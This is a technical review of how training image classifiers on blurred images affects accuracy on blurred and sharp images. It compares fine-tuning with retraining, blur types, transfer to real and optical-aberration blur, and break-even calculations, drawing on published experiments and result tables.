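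Fine-tuning with radius 4 blur raised accuracy on sharp images by half a point. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest that moderate blur acts as data augmentation, adding useful variety to the training set. That may be right, but they did not test a network fine-tuned for three more passes on sharp images alone, so the extra training could also explain the gain. So could a better match in scale, because the original network had learned from images at several scales, whereas the fine-tuning used only the scale of the test. For the same reasons, the blur in the four-radius mixture could have lowered accuracy on sharp images by somewhat more than the measured 0.29 points.

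The network's confidence on blurred images recovered along with its accuracy. Under the disk of radius 8, the average entropy of its predictions fell from 3.80 to 1.66, close to that of an even choice among five classes. On sharp images, the average loss on the correct labels, which is what training minimizes, fell slightly from 1.21 to 1.14, although top-5 accuracy also fell.

Fine-tuning also did as well as deblurring did in the test described earlier. On the same subset of images, the network fine-tuned on the four-radius mixture reached 87.2% without deblurring or information about the blur kernel.

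Dodge and Karam found gains of a similar kind with much less data. They adapted VGG-16 to four smaller tasks, two with only 25 training images per class, and tested it on blur with σ from 0 to 10. They measured the area under the curve of accuracy against blur, scaled so that perfect accuracy at every level gives 100%, so the score is roughly the average accuracy over that range.

| Task | Fine-tuned on sharp images | Fine-tuned with half the images blurred |
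|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (common objects) | 35% | 71% |
| Caltech256 (common objects) | 20% | 40% |
| Scene67 (indoor scenes) | 14% | 35% |
| 50 classes of ImageNet | 28% | 67% |

The average at least doubled in every task. These relative gains are larger than they would be in a test at mild blur, because much of the range lies beyond σ = 4, where the network trained on sharp images already has low accuracy.

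Blurring a small share of the training images may be enough to make a model much more robust to blur. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) varies that share on CIFAR-10. On test images blurred with σ = 2, accuracy rose from about 20% with no blurred training images to above 80% with 10 to 20% of them blurred. On CIFAR-10's 32-pixel images, this blur is as severe as σ = 14 on a 224-pixel image. The share of blurred training images and the strength of the blur also affect accuracy on sharp images.

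### Fine-tuning or retraining?

Fine-tuning takes less computation than training from scratch, but it starts from weights suited to sharp images and usually changes them only a little. Zhou, Song and Cheung (2017), in *On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits 28 pixels wide, using motion blur, defocus blur, noise, and all three together. For retraining, they trained small convolutional networks from scratch on the distorted images. For fine-tuning, they took networks trained on undistorted images and adjusted only the first few layers, in steps a hundredth as large.

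Fine-tuning and retraining both greatly reduced the error rate. They were about equally good at low levels of distortion, and retraining was better at high levels. The high levels were severe for such small images. The largest blur disk in the experiment, with a radius of 4 pixels, covers more than a quarter of the width of a CIFAR-10 image and corresponds to a radius of 28 on an image 224 pixels wide. Fine-tuning used fewer passes through the data and smaller steps than retraining, so more passes or larger steps might have closed some of the gap.

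To explain these results, Zhou and colleagues examined the last convolutional layer of the CIFAR-10 network. They measured how unevenly edges were distributed in its responses, taking a high value to indicate plentiful edge and texture information. Blur lowered this value in the network trained on sharp images. Fine-tuning restored it to about its level for sharp images, and retraining raised it further. They infer that fine-tuning makes the responses to blurred images resemble those to sharp ones, which the later layers can already classify, whereas retraining fits the whole network to the blurred images. That would explain why fine-tuning works quickly and why it falls behind retraining when the blur is too strong for the responses to be made similar.

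Adjusting the first three layers worked about as well as adjusting all of them. Zhou and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that blur and noise affect edges and textures more than the meaning of a picture. Dodge and Karam tested the same idea in VGG-16, whose convolutional layers form five blocks. They combined three copies of the network, one each for sharp, blurred and noisy images, and froze some layers at the weights learned from sharp images. Their scores are averages over all levels of blur and noise on Caltech101.

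| Layers free to change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 76% |
| First block only | 55% |
| First three blocks | 73% |
| All five blocks, but not the final layers | 77% |
| Everything after the third block | 74% |
| Only the final layers | 64% |

Dodge and Karam's network adapted to blur about equally well when they trained only its first three blocks or only the layers after them. It could not adapt when they trained only the first block or only the final layers. These results support a slightly different reading from their conclusion that the early layers matter most. They also agree with Yoshihara and colleagues' finding that coarser filters in the first layer explain only part of the effect of blur training. Someone with few images can freeze the final layers, which hold most of VGG-16's weights, without losing accuracy.

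Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the first three layers of AlexNet on 50,000 ImageNet training images, a small fraction of the full set, after applying motion blur, defocus blur and noise to each image at random strengths. Top-1 accuracy on distorted test images rose from 46.9% to 52.3%, recovering about half of the accuracy lost to distortion, while accuracy on sharp images stayed at 57.1%. They did not retrain AlexNet for comparison because so few images would have led to overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training images and does poorly on new ones. Their evidence that retraining is better under strong blur therefore comes only from small networks and small images.

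### Comparison with human observers

Human accuracy is a useful standard for how accurate a network could be on blurred images. Yoshihara and colleagues added a third network to the sharp-trained and mixed 16-class AlexNets described earlier, training it only on images blurred with σ = 4. All three were trained from scratch with 60 passes through the same 40,517 photographs, so the mixed network had no extra training. The researchers repeated each run eight times from different starting weights. They then asked 170 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to sort the test images into the same classes, and collected about 1,100 answers for sharp images and for each of three blurs, σ = 4, 8 and 16. The strongest blur leaves about as much detail as a thumbnail seven pixels wide, by the shrinking rule given earlier.

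The sharp-only network's accuracy fell steeply as blur increased. The blur-only network did well only at blur strengths near σ = 4. The mixed network recognized objects across a wide range of blur, about as robustly as the human observers, even though its training included only one blur width. When Yoshihara and colleagues instead drew σ at random between 0 and 4, the results did not change significantly.

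The match with people holds only for images that keep their coarse structure, since people did much better than any of the networks on images that contained only a band of fine detail. It also depends on the easy 16-class task. AlexNet networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes were more narrowly tuned to the blur in their training set, and the blur-only version could barely recognize sharp images, much like the VGG-16 that Vasiljevic and colleagues fine-tuned on radius 8 alone. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 were also more narrowly tuned, even with 16 classes. Yoshihara and colleagues suggest that the 1,000-class networks specialized more because their weights were updated many more times, and that the deeper networks did so because they learn more efficiently. If they are right, modern training, with larger networks and more images, needs a wide range of blurs more than this small AlexNet did.

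Networks trained on one kind of blur can also outperform people on that blur. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on one kind of distortion at a time, including Gaussian blur, at the same strengths they used in the test. The networks beat human observers by a large margin on the distortions they had trained on. The observers had a harder task, since they saw each image for only a fifth of a second before a pattern of noise replaced it, and they had no comparable training on the distorted images. Still, the result indicates that a standard network can learn to use information in blurred images that people do not use at a glance.

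### Fine-tuning vision transformers

The experiments so far used convolutional networks, most of them now old. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, tested ViT-B/16, a widely used transformer that divides an image into patches of 16×16 pixels. They made six altered sets from 10,000 ImageNet validation images, three with Gaussian blur (σ = 1, 2 and 4) and three with different strengths of Gaussian noise. These are ordinary distortions, despite the word "adversarial" in the title. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each set, for at most ten passes, and tested the copies on 1,000 new images.

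| Blur in fine-tuning | Top-1 accuracy on blurred images | Top-5 accuracy on blurred images |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 64.9% | 86.0% |
| σ = 1 | 72.5% | 90.5% |
| σ = 2 | 74.4% | 92.2% |
| σ = 4 | 75.3% | 92.9% |

Training on even the mildest blur raised top-1 accuracy by more than seven points, and training on the strongest raised it by ten. With 1,000 test images, each top-1 figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the small difference between σ = 2 and σ = 4 could be due to chance. Gao and colleagues conclude that training on stronger blur gives larger gains. But these comparisons use test images blurred with σ = 4, which should favor the network trained with σ = 4. A test at σ = 1 might rank the networks differently.

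Gao and colleagues report "minimal to no changes" in accuracy on sharp images, but give no figures. This is surprising, because every image in each blurred training set was blurred, and the same approach ruined VGG-16's accuracy on sharp images. The amount of training probably explains much of the difference. VGG-16 processed more than three million blurred images during fine-tuning, while the transformer processed at most 100,000. The transformer had also learned from a far larger collection of photographs beforehand. Its result shows only that a short round of blur-only fine-tuning can be harmless.

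Gao and colleagues applied the final classifier to the output of each intermediate layer and recorded where the correct class first ranked highest. For blurred images, this happened in an earlier layer after fine-tuning on blur. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks responses down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared the features active near the end of the network for a sharp image and its blurred copy, and found them about as similar before fine-tuning as after it. Yoshihara and colleagues, by contrast, found that mixed training from scratch made the responses to sharp and blurred copies clearly more alike. Brief fine-tuning may improve the use of existing features without creating many new ones.

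The copies fine-tuned on noise had the same number of training images and the same limit on passes, but their accuracy on images blurred with σ = 4 hardly changed. The gains therefore came from the blur and not simply from further training. Training on blur likewise did not improve accuracy on noisy images.

Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026), in *Better Models Through Worse Images*, found instead that blur training made AlexNet and VGG-19 more robust to both blur and noise. They also found that training on mild noise gave much weaker robustness than training on strong noise, so how severely the training images were degraded may partly explain the disagreement.

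Adding blurred images can also help much larger models. *CAD2DMD-SET* (2025) describes fine-tuning InternVL2.5-26B, a model with 26 billion weights that answers questions about images, to read the displays of digital measuring devices. The model was scored on how closely its answers matched the correct text. Fine-tuning on 10,000 images without motion blur raised its score from 32.9% to 88.9%. When about a fifth of the 10,000 images had motion blur, the score rose to 95.2% instead. Most of the improvement came from learning the task, but the blurred images removed more than half of the remaining shortfall.

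## What determines the loss of accuracy on sharp images?

Blur training lowered VGG-16's accuracy on sharp images by 0.29 points when a fifth of its training images stayed sharp, and by 75 points when none did. Besides the share of blurred images, the loss depends on the strength of the blur, the size of the images and the task. Some of the measured loss may also come from how researchers set up their comparisons.

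### Share and strength of blur

*The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* varies both the share of training images that are blurred and the strength of the blur. The experimenters used ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and 45,000 training images from CIFAR-10. They blurred 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the images with σ = 0.5, 1 or 2, and trained ten networks for each combination. When trained without blur, the network classified about 93% of sharp test images correctly.

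At σ = 0.5, accuracy on sharp images stayed around 92% even when a high share of the training images were blurred. At σ = 1 and σ = 2, it declined as the share grew, and the paper reports a drop of around 20%. The paper describes the effect as minimal at a share of 10%, so any substantial fall begins above that, but the tested shares are too far apart in the upper range to locate a steep fall precisely. The largest loss probably occurred at 100%, where the network had no sharp images to learn from. The size of the loss is also uncertain, because preliminary runs at σ = 4 showed only a slight decline, which is hard to reconcile with a 20% drop at σ = 2.

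Accuracy on blurred test images had levelled off by the time about 10% of the training images were blurred. On this task, then, blurring a larger share risks lowering accuracy on sharp images and does little to improve accuracy on blurred ones.

The amount of fine detail that remains after blurring could explain the difference between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1. The finest vertical stripes that a pixel grid can hold keep about 57% of their amplitude under a Gaussian kernel with σ = 0.5, about 1.4% with σ = 1, and almost none with σ = 2. A network trained on the mildest blur can therefore still learn from fine detail in every image. The same study's results for salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, fit this explanation. Even when a fifth of the pixels in the training images were replaced, the remaining pixels still held fine detail, and accuracy on sharp images fell only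 to about 91%.

In this study, blurred images replaced sharp ones, so when 75% of the images were blurred, only 11,250 sharp images were left. The study did not train another network on those 11,250 images alone, which would have shown how much of the loss comes from having fewer sharp examples. VGG-16 had far more sharp examples to learn from. It had already trained on more than a million sharp photographs, and the training program chose again on every pass which ones to blur.

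The amount of training probably matters too. Gao and colleagues stopped training early, and fine-tuning only on blurred images did their vision transformer little harm. They limit their conclusion to "moderate amounts of fine-tuning". They could also have missed a loss of about a point if they used as few sharp test images as blurred ones (1,000).

### Image resolution

Vasiljevic and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning with the same even mixture of sharp images and images blurred at four radii, but at scale 512 instead of 256. They also tried averaging the results from both scales. The table gives top-5 accuracy.

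| Scale | Network | Sharp | Disk, radius 4 | Disk, radius 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | Original | 90.76% | 66.86% | 22.52% |
| 512 | Fine-tuned with blur | 87.86% | 85.99% | 81.54% |
| 256 and 512 | Original | 92.17% | 80.93% | 51.40% |
| 256 and 512 | One network fine-tuned at both scales | 90.84% | 89.17% | 85.86% |
| 256 and 512 | A separate fine-tuned network for each scale | 91.10% | 89.80% | 87.09% |

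At scale 512, fine-tuning raised accuracy under the disk of radius 8 by 59 points but lowered accuracy on sharp images by 2.9 points, ten times the loss at scale 256. A likely reason is that every blur in the mixture is twice as wide at the network's input as it is at scale 256. Each 224-pixel training square also covers only a fifth of a square image, compared with about three quarters at scale 256, so a heavily blurred square may contain little that identifies the object.

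Those small squares could have lowered accuracy on sharp images even without blur. Vasiljevic and colleagues did not fine-tune a network on sharp images at scale 512, so their experiment cannot separate the two effects.

After fine-tuning, scale 256 gave better results than scale 512 on both sharp and blurred images. Using a separate network for each scale added another half point on sharp images. Vasiljevic and colleagues explain that both networks contribute when the image is sharp, but on a blurred image the 512 network spreads its probability over many classes, so the average depends mostly on the 256 network. They doubt that the gain is worth storing two networks.

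The table also shows how much the measured loss depends on the baseline. The best original system used both scales and reached 92.17% on sharp images. The network fine-tuned at scale 256 loses 1.58 points compared with that system, rather than 0.29.

### Tasks that depend on position

Blur training reduced accuracy on sharp images more in segmentation than in classification at scale 256, and it recovered less accuracy on blurred images. The table gives the overlap scores that Vasiljevic and colleagues measured for whole images and for pixels near an object's edge.

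| Test images | Whole image, original | Whole image, fine-tuned | Near edges, original | Near edges, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 70.0% | 68.2% | 55.5% | 54.2% |
| Disk, radius 2 | 63.8% | 64.8% | 47.0% | 50.2% |
| Disk, radius 4 | 50.0% | 58.7% | 33.5% | 44.2% |
| Disk, radius 6 | 35.2% | 51.3% | 21.8% | 37.3% |
| Disk, radius 8 | 23.1% | 43.0% | 13.2% | 30.5% |

Blur degrades edges because the kernel averages across them. Under a disk of radius 8, a pixel on a straight edge gets half its light from each side, and a pixel four pixels inside the object still gets about a fifth of its light from the background. The edge becomes a ramp 16 pixels wide. A model could place a long straight edge at the middle of the ramp, but a chair leg narrower than the disk merges with the background, and corners become round.

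Vasiljevic and colleagues also blame this smearing for the larger loss on sharp images. The table only weakly supports that explanation. If training on blurred edges had made the network draw sharp edges badly, the loss on sharp images should be largest near edges, but it was 1.3 points there and 1.8 points over the whole image. The original segmentation network was trained on both PASCAL VOC and COCO, while the fine-tuning used only VOC, so some of the 1.8 points could come from eight more passes through a narrower set of images.

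Simulated motion blur can make the training labels wrong. Sayed and Brostow (2020), in *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection*, studied detectors, which learn from boxes drawn around objects in sharp images. The blur kernel often traces a path that starts at the centre of its grid and leads away from it. If the path runs 40 pixels to the right, the blurred object lies on average 20 pixels to the right of its box. If the box is 80 pixels wide, an equally wide prediction centred on the blurred object overlaps it by only 60 pixels out of a combined 100, so training penalizes a correct prediction.

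Sayed and Brostow shift each kernel so that its average position is at the centre, and enlarge each box to cover every position the object passed through. Custom labels improved detection more than the other remedies they compared, which included deblurring the image first. Without centring, the training loss was noisier. The model uses the same weights to place boxes in sharp images, so wrong labels for blurred images could plausibly lower accuracy on sharp ones too.

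### Network size and number of classes

It remains unclear how network size affects the loss of accuracy on sharp images. A larger network may lose less because it has more room for features that suit each kind of image, but the recent evidence is indirect and mixed. *Generative Spatiotemporal Data Augmentation* (2025) reports results for a small and a large version of the detector YOLO, trained on COCO with artificially generated variations of the training images added. With 5,000 original images, the additions raised the small detector's mean average precision from 18.7% to 20.7%. With 35,000 images, the gain shrank to 0.6 points. The large detector gained more and kept its advantage as the data grew. *SegSTRONG-C* (2024), however, reports negligible benefits from deeper networks, from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, when segmenting surgical tools in corrupted images. Neither experiment measures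 how much accuracy networks lose on sharp images after blur training.

The number of classes may matter as well, since the AlexNet that Yoshihara and colleagues trained on 1,000 classes relied on finer detail than the one trained on 16. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compares several general ways of altering training images, none of them specifically blur. AugMix, which blends an image with randomly edited copies of itself, lowered accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures by 0.15 points but raised it by 5.35 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.58 on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so having more classes did not reduce the gain from AugMix. The size of the data set is a more likely explanation, because ImageNet has over a million training images while each CIFAR set has 50,000, and added variety helps more when there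 are fewer images.

The pattern was different for StyleAug, which scrambles texture by repainting images in random artistic styles. It raised accuracy by 0.34 points on CIFAR-10 but lowered it by 26 points on CIFAR-100. Strong blur also removes texture, so this result may be a better guide to the effect of training on blurred images. One possible explanation is that models need texture to distinguish CIFAR-100's hundred narrow classes but not CIFAR-10's ten broad ones. However, CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many images per class, which could explain some of the difference.

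### Is the trade-off necessary?

With unlimited data and a large enough network, blur training need not cost anything on most sharp images. For any picture x, let s(x) be how often it occurs among sharp images and b(x) how often it occurs among blurred ones. Let Pₛ(y|x) and P_b(y|x) be the probabilities of class y in the two cases. If a share p of the training images is blurred, the output that minimizes the average loss is

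[(1 − p) · s(x) · Pₛ(y|x) + p · b(x) · P_b(y|x)] / [(1 − p) · s(x) + p · b(x)].

Where b(x) is zero, this reduces to Pₛ(y|x), the best answer for a sharp image, for any p that leaves some images sharp. The best answers for sharp and blurred images conflict only if the same picture could be either. For instance, a picture of a soft grey shape on the water might be a sharp photograph of a ship in fog or a blurred photograph of a whale. Strongly blurred pictures cause little conflict because they rarely look like sharp ones. Mildly blurred pictures often look like sharp ones, but the conflict is still small because mild blur hardly changes which class is most likely.

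Telling sharp and blurred images apart isn't difficult. Dodge and Karam trained a network with only 98,500 weights, against VGG-16's 135 million, to set how far to rely on each of three copies of VGG-16 that they had trained for sharp, blurred and noisy images. Even when this small network picked just one copy for each image, the average accuracy over all levels of blur and noise was one to three points higher than that of a single VGG-16 trained on everything. That margin is a rough estimate of the accuracy lost by using one network for all images, though it isn't measured on sharp images alone. It may also be too high, because only a quarter of the single network's training images were blurred, compared with half for the copy trained for blur.

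Ordinary mixed training doesn't seem to produce separate features for sharp and blurred images, since the network that Yoshihara and colleagues studied used common features for both. If training makes the network rely more on coarser features, it may use less of the fine detail in sharp images, which would reduce accuracy most on tasks with many similar classes.

The evidence for limited capacity as the cause is weak. ResNet-18 classified more than 99% of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly after ordinary training, although this does not prove that it had room for every useful feature of both sharp and blurred images. The blur-only VGG-16's accuracy on sharp images collapsed because it had no sharp training images, not because it lacked capacity. The same network reached 91% on sharp images when half of its training images were sharp.

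Sharing early filters explains little of the loss, evidently because early filters learned from sharp images work well enough on blurred ones. When Dodge and Karam's three copies shared a first block frozen after training on sharp images, average accuracy on Caltech101 was 77%, compared with 76% when they shared nothing, and accuracy on Caltech256 and Scene67 did not change. Accuracy clearly fell, to 72% on Caltech101, only when the copies shared their first four blocks. Sayed and Brostow likewise saw no apparent difference between training all five blocks of their detector on blurred images and leaving the first two fixed.

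Another explanation is the limited number of training images. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) proved that adding altered examples can increase the error on unaltered ones even if every label is correct and the model can represent the true rule. In a simplified version of their example, a model predicts a number as u·a + v·b, where a and b are two features of an image, and the true rule is u = 1 and v = 0. The few original training images all have a = b = 0, so they give no information about the weights, and a training method that prefers small weights leaves both at zero. If the training set then gains one altered image with a = b = 1 and the correct answer, 1, the smallest weights that fit it are u = v = ½. For an unaltered image with a = 0 and b = 1, the model now predicts ½, whereas before it predicted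 the correct answer, 0.

The model has correctly learned that a matters, but it has also wrongly learned that b does. Whether it improves depends on how much each feature varies in new images. Let A and B be the average squares of a and b in those images, and suppose the two features are uncorrelated. The average squared error was A before the extra image and is (A + B)/4 after it, so the model gets worse whenever B is more than three times A. If the true rule had been u = v = 1, the same kind of extra image would have led to the right weights.

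More varied data would correct the mistake, and Raghunathan and colleagues found signs of this in experiments on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with adversarial changes, the worst small alterations an attacker could choose. The gap in error on unaltered images between these networks and ordinary ones narrowed as the training set grew. Adding unlabelled images, and training the robust network to match the ordinary network's predictions on them, also reduced error on both unaltered and adversarially altered images. These experiments did not involve blur, but the argument applies to any altered copies that keep their labels.

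It also helps explain why mild blur can raise accuracy on sharp images, as when blur of radius 4 raised VGG-16's by half a point. Extra examples can correct a network's weights as well as distort them. Mild blur keeps most of the useful detail but weakens the finest patterns, some of which help tell the training images apart but are useless on new ones. The gain is not dependable, since blur with σ = 0.5 left accuracy on sharp images about the same in the CIFAR-10 study.

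### When blur training pays

Whether a loss on sharp images is acceptable depends on how many blurred images the model will meet. Suppose training costs c points on sharp images and gains g points on blurred ones, and a share q of the images in use is blurred. Average accuracy changes by

q · g − (1 − q) · c,

which is positive when q is greater than c / (c + g). The table applies this break-even formula to the results of Vasiljevic and colleagues.

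| Training | Loss on sharp images, c | Gain at radius 8, g | Break-even share, radius 8 | Break-even share, radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, scale 256 | 0.29 | 26.04 | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Mixture, scale 512 | 2.90 | 59.02 | 4.7% | 13% |
| Mixture, segmentation | 1.8 | 19.9 | 8.3% | 17% |
| Radius 8 only, scale 256 | 74.78 | 27.46 | 73% | never |

At scale 256, training on the mixture raises overall accuracy if at least about one image in ninety is blurred with the disk of radius 8. Training on radius 8 alone raises it only if at least nearly three quarters of the images have that blur. Training on radius 8 alone also lowered accuracy on images blurred with radius 4, so it doesn't raise overall accuracy on any mix of those and sharp images.

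The calculation assumes that all the blurred images have the same blur. In practice most blur is mild, and blur training improves accuracy less on mildly blurred images. For example, if 90% of a segmentation system's images are sharp, 6% have blur of radius 2, 3% of radius 4 and 1% of radius 8, then one image in ten is blurred, which is above the 8.3% in the table. But blur training would still lower the average, because the gains total 0.06 × 1.0 + 0.03 × 8.7 + 0.01 × 19.9 = 0.52 points and the loss is 0.90 × 1.8 = 1.62 points. These totals are approximate, because the overlap score for segmentation pools pixels across images and does not average exactly.

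The formula is also sensitive to small errors in c. If three more passes on sharp images alone would have raised VGG-16 to 91.36%, the accuracy it reached with radius 4, then the true loss at scale 256 is 0.77 points and the break-even share is 2.9% instead of 1.1%.

The formula weights all mistakes equally. If a mistake on a blurred image does k times as much harm as one on a sharp image, perhaps because a vehicle's camera blurs most when the vehicle is moving fast, the break-even share becomes c / (c + k·g). With k = 10, this share drops from 8.3% to 0.9% for segmentation at radius 8. A system that can detect blur reliably may avoid the loss entirely by using the original network for sharp images and the blur-trained one for the rest, though it must store both.

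## Does training on one kind of blur help with other kinds and with real photographs?

Training on one kind of blur usually improves accuracy on other kinds, though less than training on those kinds directly. How much carries over depends on how similar the blurs are in strength and direction, and a poor match can lower accuracy. Blur training also helps on real blurry images. In tests of object detectors, a single network trained on simulated blur recovered a quarter to a half of the accuracy lost to real or nearly real motion blur.

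### Defocus and motion

Vasiljevic and colleagues also tested their fine-tuned VGG-16 networks on camera shake and on horizontal motion over 8 pixels. They fine-tuned one more network on camera shake, keeping a fifth of the images sharp and blurring the rest with 10,000 random paths that did not appear in the test. The table gives top-5 accuracy at scale 256.

| Images used in fine-tuning | Disk, radius 8 | Camera shake | Horizontal line, length 8 |
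|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 60.97% | 69.02% | 83.32% |
| Sharp and radius 4 | 66.90% | 73.18% | 81.09% |
| Sharp and radius 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 87.01% | 80.78% | 80.66% |
| Radius 8 only | 88.43% | 60.52% | 28.02% |
| Sharp and camera shake | 82.36% | 88.84% | 88.52% |

Training on the mixture of four defocus blurs raised accuracy under camera shake by 12 points, about 60% of the gain from training on camera shake itself. Camera-shake training transferred better. It raised accuracy under the disk of radius 8 by 21 points, about 80% of the gain from the defocus mixture, with almost no loss of accuracy on sharp images. It also raised accuracy under horizontal motion by 5 points, whereas every form of defocus training lowered it.

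Vasiljevic and colleagues attribute the loss under horizontal motion to the direction of the blur. Defocus weakens fine detail in all directions, but horizontal motion leaves horizontal stripes intact. Training on sharp and defocused images therefore includes no images with crisp horizontal edges and smeared vertical ones. Camera-shake training includes images blurred mostly in one direction as well as images blurred in all directions, because a shaking camera's path may run nearly straight or double back on itself.

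The network fine-tuned on radius 8 alone fits this account. It scored 16% on sharp images, 28% under horizontal motion and 61% under camera shake, so its accuracy rose as the test images came closer to a wide blur in all directions. But the variety of kernels could also explain the results, since camera-shake training used 10,000 and the defocus mixture only four. Fine-tuning on four camera paths would have shown whether the number of kernels or their directions made the difference.

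*Impact of Image Blur on Classification and Augmentation of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Lébl, Šroubek and Flusser, 2023) compared four kinds of blur kernel on more equal terms: a square with equal weights, a square with random weights, a Gaussian and a line of motion. They retrained a ResNet-18 on one kind at a time and tested it on all four. One task was to recognize 38 people, each from a single photograph, with kernels 125 pixels wide on images 256 pixels wide. The other was to tell apart cats, dogs, goats, deer and cattle in ImageNet photographs, with kernels 19 pixels wide. Each cell of the table gives accuracy on faces, then on animals.

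| Training blur | Equal-weight square | Random-weight square | Gaussian | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight square | 99.6% / 72% | 99.6% / 69% | 46.6% / 67% | 38.6% / 58% |
| Random-weight square | 99.6% / 69% | 99.6% / 71% | 29.2% / 69% | 45.5% / 60% |
| Gaussian | 24.8% / 67% | 20.4% / 67% | 99.9% / 70% | 55.7% / 70% |
| Motion | 40.0% / 63% | 34.3% / 60% | 82.0% / 68% | 99.9% / 74% |

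On faces, training on either of the two square kernels worked equally well for the other, probably because random weights spread over a large square average out to nearly the same blur as equal weights. Most other mismatches between training and test blur lowered accuracy considerably. Training on motion blur helped with Gaussian blur much more than the reverse, the same asymmetry seen in VGG-16.

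Lébl and colleagues conclude that knowing the type of blur is crucial, but their results on animals support a milder claim. The worst mismatch between training and test blur lowered accuracy on animals by 16 points, most lowered it far less, and the asymmetry between Gaussian and motion blur disappeared. The animal task is closer to ordinary use than the face task, in which the blur covered half the width of the image and the network only had to match blurred copies to 38 known pictures, one per person.

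They also varied the strength of the blur, with all four kernels in the training set. On animals, training on every third kernel width up to 15 pixels worked as well as training on every width. But when the training blurs were all narrower than 15 pixels, the network did poorly on images blurred at that width. On faces, it could handle blurs only about 10 pixels wider than any in training. As with VGG-16, the training blurs need to be as strong as those expected in use, but training doesn't need to include every strength below that.

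### How real blur differs from simulated blur

All of these tests blurred the whole image with one kernel, but real blur is rarely uniform. The size of a defocus kernel depends on how far an object is from the distance in focus, so a portrait may show a sharp face against blurred trees. This difference fades for distant objects, and Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023) note in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* that a typical car camera blurs everything beyond several metres practically equally. Movement also blurs images unevenly. A passing cyclist blurs while the street behind stays sharp, and a rotating camera blurs the corners of the picture more than the centre.

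Real and computer-generated blur also differ at very bright spots, because a sensor cannot record brightness above a maximum. Suppose a street lamp fills one pixel and is 20 times as bright as that maximum. A lens that is out of focus by a radius of 4 pixels spreads the lamp's light over 49 pixels, each of which receives 20/49, or 41%, of the maximum, so the photograph shows a clearly visible disk. In a sharp photograph, the sensor has already cut the lamp's brightness to the maximum. Blurring that photograph by computer gives each of the 49 pixels only 1/49, or 2%, of the maximum, and the lamp nearly disappears.

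The camera adds further differences between real and simulated blur. Cameras usually store brightness on a curved scale that gives more steps to dark tones. When real blur mixes light equally from black and white areas, a typical curve stores the result at about 73% of the maximum, while simulated blur that averages the stored values gives 50%. Sensor noise also enters after the lens has blurred the light, so a real blurry photograph keeps its fine grain. Simulated blur smooths the grain along with the image. For example, averaging over 49 pixels cuts independent noise to a seventh.

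### Lens aberrations

Real lenses also blur an image in ways that a disk does not capture. An ideal lens bends the light from a distant point into a wave that converges on a single point of the sensor. In a real lens, the wave is slightly misshapen, and its errors are called aberrations. Opticians describe the misshapen wave as a sum of standard shapes, the Zernike polynomials Zₙ, each with an amount Aₙ measured in wavelengths of light. The kernel follows from

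k = |F[exp(2πi · Σ Aₙ Zₙ)]|²,

where F is the Fourier transform over the lens opening. Different terms produce different kernels. Astigmatism stretches a point in one direction, coma gives it a tail like a comet's, and trefoil gives it three arms. The kernels also differ between red, green and blue light, so edges acquire coloured fringes.

Müller and colleagues used these kernels to build OpticsBench, a set of ImageNet validation images blurred with four corruptions (astigmatism, coma, trefoil, and defocus combined with spherical aberration) at five severities. They matched the size of each kernel to the ImageNet-C disk of the same severity, so differences in accuracy should come mainly from the kernel's shape and colour. They describe the stronger severities as an upper bound for whole photographs because real lenses blur less, though a distant pedestrian only tens of pixels tall may be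 comparably blurred.

*Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection* (Müller, Braun and Keuper, 2025) extended the benchmark. Across 13 networks of various designs, average accuracy fell from 76.6% on unaltered images to 42.7% on OpticsBench. Accuracy fell further for networks fine-tuned to recognize car models, from 88.0% to 35.2%. For networks fine-tuned on flower species, it fell from 95.5% to 61.7%.

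Müller and colleagues tested whether a model's rank under disk blur predicts its rank under aberrations. For the 50 best models at the second-highest severity, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) averaged 0.21. Kendall's τ is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order and 0 if half the pairs do, so 0.21 means that about 60% of pairs kept their order. They conclude that disk blur is a weak proxy for other blurs. This conclusion holds for choosing between good models, but including only the best 50 narrows the range of accuracies, which tends to lower a rank correlation.

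Müller and colleagues proposed a matching form of blur augmentation, OpticsAugment, in the 2023 paper. For each training image x, it picks an aberration kernel k at random and computes

(1 − p) · x + p · (k∗x),

with p drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Even where the kernel removes a spatial frequency completely, the blend keeps a share 1 − p of its amplitude. Most training images therefore retain some fine detail, which may help explain why accuracy on unaltered images changed little. It rose by up to a point in three of the five networks they trained and fell by about two points in the others. They trained each network with and without OpticsAugment on 100 classes of ImageNet, using kernels of the middle severity.

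The table shows how well the gains carried over to other blurs for one of these networks, DenseNet161, at the middle severity. The last column compares each gain with how far the blur lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from the 79.2% it reached on unaltered images.

| Test blur | Ordinary training | OpticsAugment | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four aberrations (average) | 28.3% | 57.8% | 58% |
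| Gaussian | 36.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Disk (defocus) | 32.0% | 50.4% | 39% |
| Zoom | 48.0% | 56.9% | 29% |
| Motion | 43.5% | 50.6% | 20% |
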